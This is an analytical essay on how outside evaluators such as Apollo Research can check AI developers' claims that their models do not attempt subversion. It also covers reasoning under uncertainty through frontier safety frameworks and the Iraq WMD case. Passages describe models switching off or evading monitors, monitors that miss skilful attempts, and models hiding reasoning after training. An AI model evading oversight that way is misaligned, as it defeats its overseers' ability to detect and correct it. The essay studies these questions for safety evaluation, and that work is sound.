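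Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The pilot goes well beyond most earlier testing, though the criticism of the promise is fair. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers among what evaluators can receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. By comparison, Apollo had two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6.

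### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give.

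Chen said, according to Infobae, that evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers wrong.

Both men could be describing the same offer, since a company's largest reinforcement learning run may contain an enormous amount of evidence and still be one part of one model's training. Their disagreement matters because Apollo has agreed to assess claims about internal use as well as training, and data from one training run, however much there is, doesn't show what a model did afterwards.

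Nightingale called the access "insufficient" and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That prediction looks right for claims about OpenAI's models in general, if Apollo gets no more access. Apollo might still reach a conclusion about a narrower claim, such as one about what this run rewarded.

Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI refused nothing, because the talks were still going on as of 5 December and both sides may prefer to settle the details in private. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell which requests OpenAI would refuse.

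### Four claims and the records they need

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They concern *subversion*, which means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. In OpenAI's version, they are:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
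2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

To check the first claim, Apollo Research needs a *training-run assessment*, which examines how a model developed as well as the finished model. In July 2026, Apollo called for outsiders to carry out these assessments as standard practice. A model that hides its aims skilfully at the end of training may have hidden them less well earlier, so the assessor looks at intermediate checkpoints, training data, and the changes the developer made during training.

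Assessors need to see the rewards as well as the training transcripts. If a transcript shows a model switching off a monitor but the score is missing, they can't tell whether training encouraged or discouraged this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will get transcripts from reinforcement learning with the available reasoning and rewards. But developers also train models on written examples, and if Apollo saw none of those, their effect would be "not assessed".

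She also needs the record of what OpenAI changed. A developer that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of reasoning that looks better. Later transcripts would look clean whether the model had lost the tendency behind the alarming reasoning or only stopped writing about it.

The second claim requires testing the model itself. If Apollo tests an early checkpoint and OpenAI keeps training, the later model is "not assessed". OpenAI's wording is also easier to satisfy than Apollo's original, under which strong tests should *suggest that the model has no propensity* for subversion. If Apollo can't see the chain of thought, internal activity or some other sign of whether the model recognised that it was being tested, it might have to leave the propensity "not assessed", as it did with Opus 4.6.

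To assess the third claim, Apollo needs logs of internal use, including sessions that OpenAI's monitors did not flag. OpenAI's description of the access mentions "monitoring systems and flagged behaviors". If Apollo saw only the flagged sessions, everything the monitors missed would be "not assessed", including any attempt skilful enough to evade them. If the scope is only one part of one model's training, the whole claim is "not assessed".

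The fourth claim is about whether the monitors detect subversive reasoning, so a record with no detections can't establish it. Apollo would need a positive control, such as planted examples of subversive reasoning. If it can't run the monitors on such examples or get reliable figures from someone who has, the claim is "not assessed".

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a log without alarms is weak evidence unless the monitors would detect subversive reasoning. The fourth does not depend on the third, since monitors could work perfectly at a company whose models constantly attempt subversion.

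### What Apollo's silence will mean

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Readers will have to interpret whatever is missing from them. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, cover several kinds of gap:

- *Redactions.* OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
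- *Attestations.* Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- *Limits.* Apollo can list the questions it could not assess, and explain how redactions and missing attestations affect its conclusions.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. So if unapproved employees stay silent, that is poor evidence that they have no concerns, for much the same reason that silence was poor evidence under the old exit agreements. Silence from approved employees is better evidence, but OpenAI picked them, and they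 may be cautious because Infobae reports that formal conversations go on record.

The right to describe limits is the most valuable of these terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. METR and Redwood Research had only part of this right when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

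If a summary written on those terms doesn't mention some part of the monitoring system, the evaluators may have found that part sound, skipped it, or described a serious flaw in a passage that OpenAI removed. If Apollo marks every redaction and lists every question it could not assess, a reader can rule out a removed passage and some of the ways the part could have been skipped. But the list has to be complete, and permission to mention gaps doesn't guarantee that Apollo will mention all of them.

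Under its terms, Transluce can never share results about internal-only models with the public, so a lack of bad news from Transluce about those models will not be evidence of whether they have problems.

### Reasons for refusing access

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get around them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Even the probabilities a model gives to words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers also need staff to answer evaluators' questions and supervise their visits.

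The security argument for limiting access is strongest for the model's weights, because a thief could copy them and use the model without restriction. It is weaker for training transcripts, which are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so a developer can let evaluators read them on its own computers and limit how much they copy out. Short secrets are harder to protect this way. An evaluator who reads a one-sentence description of a new training method can remember it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

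Other industries handle similar problems with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and staff who coordinate visits. Charnock and colleagues think these methods would probably work for AI too. Technical methods could also let evaluators test a model without seeing secrets, but they are still awkward at large scale. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) stresses that evaluators need privacy as well. If a developer can read the test questions, it might train its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

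Lack of staff time is a good reason to refuse a request that would take engineers weeks, but not to withhold a log that already exists. This reason can also be temporary, as it was for the full set of Hugging Face transcripts.

A refusal is evidence of a problem only if a developer with something to hide would be more likely to refuse than one without. Suppose an outsider is 30% confident that a company's model has attempted subversion. She thinks the company would refuse to hand over the weights 95% of the time if the model had and 90% if it hadn't. A refusal would then raise her confidence only to 31%. Now suppose an evaluator asks to read the monitor's alerts on the company's own computers, with trade secrets blacked out. If a company with a problem would refuse this request 60% of the time and one without would refuse 20% of the time, this refusal alone would raise the outsider's confidence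 from 30% to 56%.

Before drawing an adverse inference, an evaluator should name the record she wants, check that it exists, offer a way of seeing it that meets the developer's stated objection, and record the answer. The public accounts of the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI describe no refusal of such an offer, so they don't yet support an inference that OpenAI is hiding subversion. They do support the weaker conclusion that Apollo may be unable to rule it out.

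OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. If it keeps to that, outsiders can infer less from a refusal about what the data contains. But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is complying without seeing the data, and the permitted reasons for withholding it (technical infeasibility, security and intellectual property) are broad enough to cover many refusals.

An evaluator also has to be willing to report a refusal. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. An evaluator with other business to lose may leave an embarrassing refusal out of its report, and readers would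 mistake the gap for full cooperation.

### A model report entry

General warnings don't tell readers which settings the testers missed. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is correct, but it is true of every model.

*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, proposes a fuller template. The template covers the auditor's identity, scope, methods, resources and access, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed it, along with justifications, limitations and assumptions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends that a report state the claim the evaluation was designed to test.

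An evaluator can apply the same idea to each claim separately. In this invented entry, a company used a model in a million internal sessions over three months, and its monitor flagged 2,000 of them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model never tried to evade monitoring during internal use from March to May. |
| Evidence seen | All 2,000 flagged sessions, and a random 3,000 of the 938,000 unflagged sessions outside the security team. The evaluator found no attempts. In a control test, the same reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted attempts. She did not examine the other 935,000 sessions. |
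| Evidence withheld, and why | All 60,000 sessions from the company's security team, none of them flagged. The company cited the risk of leaking unpatched software flaws. The evaluator offered to read them on site with the flaws blacked out, and the company refused. |
| What it could change | One real attempt would make the claim false. Hacking work may give the model more reason and opportunity to evade monitoring, so the other sessions are a poor guide to these. |
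| Verdict | Not assessed for the security team. Not shown for the other sessions, although a rate above about 1 in 800 is unlikely among the unflagged ones. Not shown for all internal use. |

The 1 in 800 limit comes from the rule of three, adjusted for the reviewers' 80% detection rate, which gives 3 / (3,000 × 0.8). At that rate, there could still be more than 1,100 attempts among the 938,000 unflagged sessions, so the sample doesn't justify saying "never". The planted attempts may also have been easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true limit is higher.

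The entry gives separate counts for the 935,000 sessions that the evaluator chose not to read and the 60,000 that she was not allowed to read. If the company redacts its reason for withholding something, the report should keep the field and mark it "redacted", because a reader who sees no field will probably assume that the company withheld nothing.

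## Deciding while the answer is unknown

The company in that invented entry still has to decide whether its security team should keep using the model. "Not assessed" describes the evidence, but the decision also depends on how much harm an undetected attempt would do and what it would take to prevent one.

Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution costing *C* would prevent it completely. Going without the precaution costs *pL* on average. Taking it costs *C*, whether or not the harm was coming. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*:

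**take the precaution if p > C / L**

If the loss is 100 and the precaution costs 20, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm is above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should go without it, although she can't rule the harm out. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would be 2%, and she should take the precaution even though her estimate is still 10%.

A precaution that prevents only half the harm is worth taking only at twice the probability, or 40% in the first case. The rule also compares average outcomes, so a company that would go bankrupt from a loss of 100 might reasonably act below 20%. She may also be unable to settle on a single probability. If she can say only that it lies between 5% and 15%, she can still decide when the threshold is 2% or 20%, but not when it is 10%.

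### What an inspection is worth

She may also be able to inspect before she decides. At a 10% chance of harm, her best choice without an inspection is to skip the precaution, at an average cost of 10. A perfect inspection would reveal a coming harm 10% of the time, and she would pay 20 for the precaution only in those cases. Her average cost would fall to 2, so the inspection is worth up to 8.

| Chance of harm | Best choice without looking | Average cost | Average cost with a perfect inspection | Inspection is worth up to |
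|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No precaution | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | No precaution | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | Either | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | Precaution | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | Precaution | 20 | 18 | 2 |

Looking is worth most at the threshold, and little when she is already nearly sure what to do.

Real inspections miss things. If this one had an 80% chance of revealing the harm and never raised a false alarm, she would pay for the precaution 8% of the time and suffer the loss 2% of the time. Her average cost would be 3.6, so the inspection would be worth up to 6.4. A weaker inspection can be worth nothing. Suppose she starts with a 50% estimate of harm and the inspection would reveal the harm only half the time. Finding nothing would lower her estimate to 33%, which is still above the 20% threshold, so she would take the precaution whatever the inspectors found.

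### Which way to err

Sometimes no one can investigate further, and a default rule settles the matter. A good default depends on which mistake is worse. If convicting an innocent person is *k* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then to do the least harm on average, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above *k* / (*k* + 1). William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Setting *k* = 10 to match his ratio gives a threshold of about 91%. A court that insists on 95% is treating a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

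Medicines regulators usually set the opposite default. A company must show that a new drug works and is safe enough before selling it, so doubt keeps the drug off the market. This makes sense if selling a dangerous drug would do much more harm than delaying a good one. But delay also harms people, such as the heart attack patients who went without clot-dissolving drugs while doctors were slow to recognize the drugs' value.

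A court can acquit a defendant because of doubt without finding him innocent, and a regulator can refuse a drug for lack of data without finding it dangerous. Someone who has to decide a different question about the defendant or the drug should therefore go back to the evidence.

### How AI developers act on "cannot rule out"

AI developers set their own defaults for uncertain cases in *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that describe dangerous capabilities and the protections a model needs once it has them. Anthropic requires stronger protections for a model that reaches a capability threshold, and also for one it has not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

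Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for its third level of protection, ASL-3. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still studying whether its ordinary protections would have been enough.

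The new measures included filters that block a narrow class of information, at first only about biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also wanted practice with these measures before it definitely needed them. It kept the option of removing them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run software for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated the agent "High" for biology and chemistry, the level OpenAI defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past it.

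The test results pointed in both directions:

- On ten very hard biology questions that needed extensive literature searches, the agent answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
- On questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than the other models tested but below the median expert's 42%.
- Outside specialists found that it gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing new biological threats that would work.
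- Seven other experts thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. They also thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that some of its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Some of the low scores were weak evidence that the model lacked the ability being tested. During part of SecureBio's testing, the agent stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI described its results in general as a lower bound on what the model could do.

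Mixed evidence can be enough to justify a safeguard when the possible loss is very large. The *p* in the rule is the chance of an attack that the safeguard would stop, which is much smaller than the chance that the model has the capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model could help a novice and, if it could, a 1% chance that someone would use it for an attack that the safeguard would stop. Then *p* is 0.3%. If the loss from an attack would be 1,000 times the cost of the safeguard, the threshold is 0.1%. Since *p* is higher, the developer should add the safeguard. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) made this kind of argument. He could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice, but thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it rated its GPT-5 reasoning model High.

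### Too cautious or not cautious enough

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. But a developer can't rule out much about any strong model, so one that restricted everything it could not clear might never stop adding restrictions. The burden falls partly on biologists and chemists with legitimate questions. Anthropic admits that its filters sometimes block such questions and require a moderate amount of extra computing. It limits the burden by aiming the filters at a narrow range of requests and exempting some users it has vetted.

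Other critics think developers have too much discretion in deciding that a model is safe. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may have been right about Opus 4, but "ruled out" is a much stronger claim than "could not rule out", and outsiders can't judge the search behind it without knowing what the company was looking for.

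The problem is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so a reader can't tell what probability of harm would make the company act. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

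These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may be more careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company could reach 54% by copying the best existing practice on each criterion, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

OpenAI used the same language in August 2026 about "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and Astra's later success in the Zero Energy test suggests that the caution was justified. The frameworks now also have some legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish one, and a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company has promised only to "consider" a measure, it would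 be hard to show that it broke that promise.

### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

Governments made the opposite error before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they treated weapons that nobody could account for as weapons that existed. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq destroyed many of them that year without inspectors present and could not later produce adequate evidence of this, which left UN inspectors with long lists of missing items.

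One of these items was a quantity of bacterial growth medium. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, inspectors had reported that Iraq *could* have used it to make about three times as much anthrax as it had admitted. In a speech on 7 October 2002, President George W. Bush said the inspectors had concluded that Iraq had "likely produced" two to four times the declared amount (Bush 2002, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). In the next sentence he called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". A day later, the White House's *Global Message* (2002) listed among its key points that Iraq "has a massive stockpile" of chemical and biological weapons.

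Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the fullest version of the case on 5 February 2003 (*U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). He listed 550 shells of mustard gas, 30,000 empty munitions and other items that Iraq had never accounted for, and gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. He also cited intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants, so his case did not rest on the missing items alone.

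Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, had already warned against the inference. In January he told the Security Council that earlier inspection reports did not contend that such weapons remained in Iraq, but did not exclude it either (quoted in UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). On 14 February he said of a document suggesting that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist" (Blix, *Briefing of the Security Council*, 2003). By then his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections in 11 weeks and had found no weapons of mass destruction except a small number of empty chemical munitions.

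Suppose an outsider was 50% confident that Iraq had a chemical stockpile. If it did, it would certainly lack proof of having destroyed it. If it did not, she thinks there was still a 70% chance it would lack proof, because it had destroyed the stockpile in secret. The missing proof therefore raises her confidence only to 59%. If the inspectors had a 40% chance of finding a real stockpile by mid-February, their failure to find one lowers it to 46%. She should take a 46% chance seriously, but she can't honestly say "we know". The Carnegie Endowment found that US officials repeatedly said "we know" when the accurate wording was "we suspect" or "we cannot exclude".

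After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found none of the suspected stockpiles. Its head, Charles Duelfer, testified in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks after the 1991 war, though searchers occasionally found old chemical munitions that predated the war (Arms Control Today, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, 2004). RFE/RL quotes him as saying that he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, but that in his judgment there were none.

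It was reasonable to suspect that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used chemical weapons before. In 1991 inspectors had searched its main nuclear site and found no sign of a weapons programme, and a defector then revealed a very large one. Inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq therefore deserved less trust than the number of inspections suggests. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the official US inquiry into the intelligence failure, accepts that Iraq's history justified the hypothesis. It criticises analysts for coming to treat it as so settled that they required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

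Some analysts then read contrary evidence as a sign of concealment, as Earl Warren had done with the absence of sabotage. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that it said were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts treated the explanation as a cover story for a nuclear programme. By then, analysts would have had difficulty recognising better evidence. The main informant on mobile biological weapons factories, codenamed Curveball, had made up his account, and CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because he told them what they already believed.

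Powell was right that the Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq. Blix agreed, and in June 2003 he said again that the world could not have confidence in Iraq's disarmament without evidence from Iraq (Blix 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). Placing the burden on Iraq justified withholding trust and continuing inspections, but not concluding that the weapons existed.

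Bush also argued that the United States had "every reason to assume the worst". When the possible loss is large enough, the threshold rule can support acting on a fairly small probability, but only if the precaution is cheap and works. War was extremely expensive, and the Carnegie Endowment points out that invading might not have removed the danger, since weapons materials or scientists could have disappeared when the government collapsed. A country also can't go to war over every threat where it could assume the worst.

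Continuing UN inspections in Iraq would have been a cheaper way to learn more. Inspections in the 1990s had cost $25 million to $30 million a year, while the American search after the invasion was expected to cost $900 million over 15 months. Waiting would have cost more than the inspectors' budget, because Iraq cooperated largely under pressure from the US troops on its borders. Still, inspections are most valuable when they might prevent a very serious mistake, and the inspectors were willing to continue.

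### Proving a negative

Iraq's government could fairly have asked how to prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction, and an AI developer can fairly ask how to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If "unknown" always meant "keep looking", neither could ever satisfy a determined doubter. The answer is to specify in advance a search that would be enough for the decision if it found nothing.

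For a search with coverage *c* and sensitivity *s*, and no false alarms, a null result multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − *cs*. The search is strong enough if this brings the odds down to the threshold:

**1 − cs ≤ threshold odds / prior odds**

Suppose someone thinks harm is 50% likely and would skip a precaution if the probability fell to 20%. Her odds of harm would have to fall from 1:1 to 1:4. A search that finds nothing can lower them that far without coming close to proof, provided it had at least a 75% chance of finding the harm if it was there.

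Dropping a precaution requires stronger evidence when the precaution is a small burden and the harm it guards against is terrible. Suppose a developer is 30% confident that its model has a dangerous capability, and would drop a safeguard only if that fell to 2%. Tests that find nothing would justify dropping it only if they had at least a 95% chance of revealing the capability if it existed. The developer would have to support that figure with the kinds of evidence needed to show inability, such as strong elicitation and reasons to think the model was trying. If it can't, it should keep the safeguard, which doesn't require claiming that the model is dangerous.

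Specifying the search beforehand also stops both sides from changing the standard once they see the result. Anthropic can remove its extra protections from a model it concludes is below the threshold, but outsiders could check that decision only if they knew which result would justify it.

Blix told Iraq that it would help to provide records of the destruction and private interviews with people who had carried it out. In February 2003 Iraq supplied 83 names from its chemical programme. Before they had to leave, the inspectors had time to interview only a handful of the people said to have destroyed chemical and biological weapons. South Africa had already met a similar demand after giving up its nuclear weapons programme. According to Blix, it won the world's confidence by cooperating wholeheartedly with inspectors for two years.
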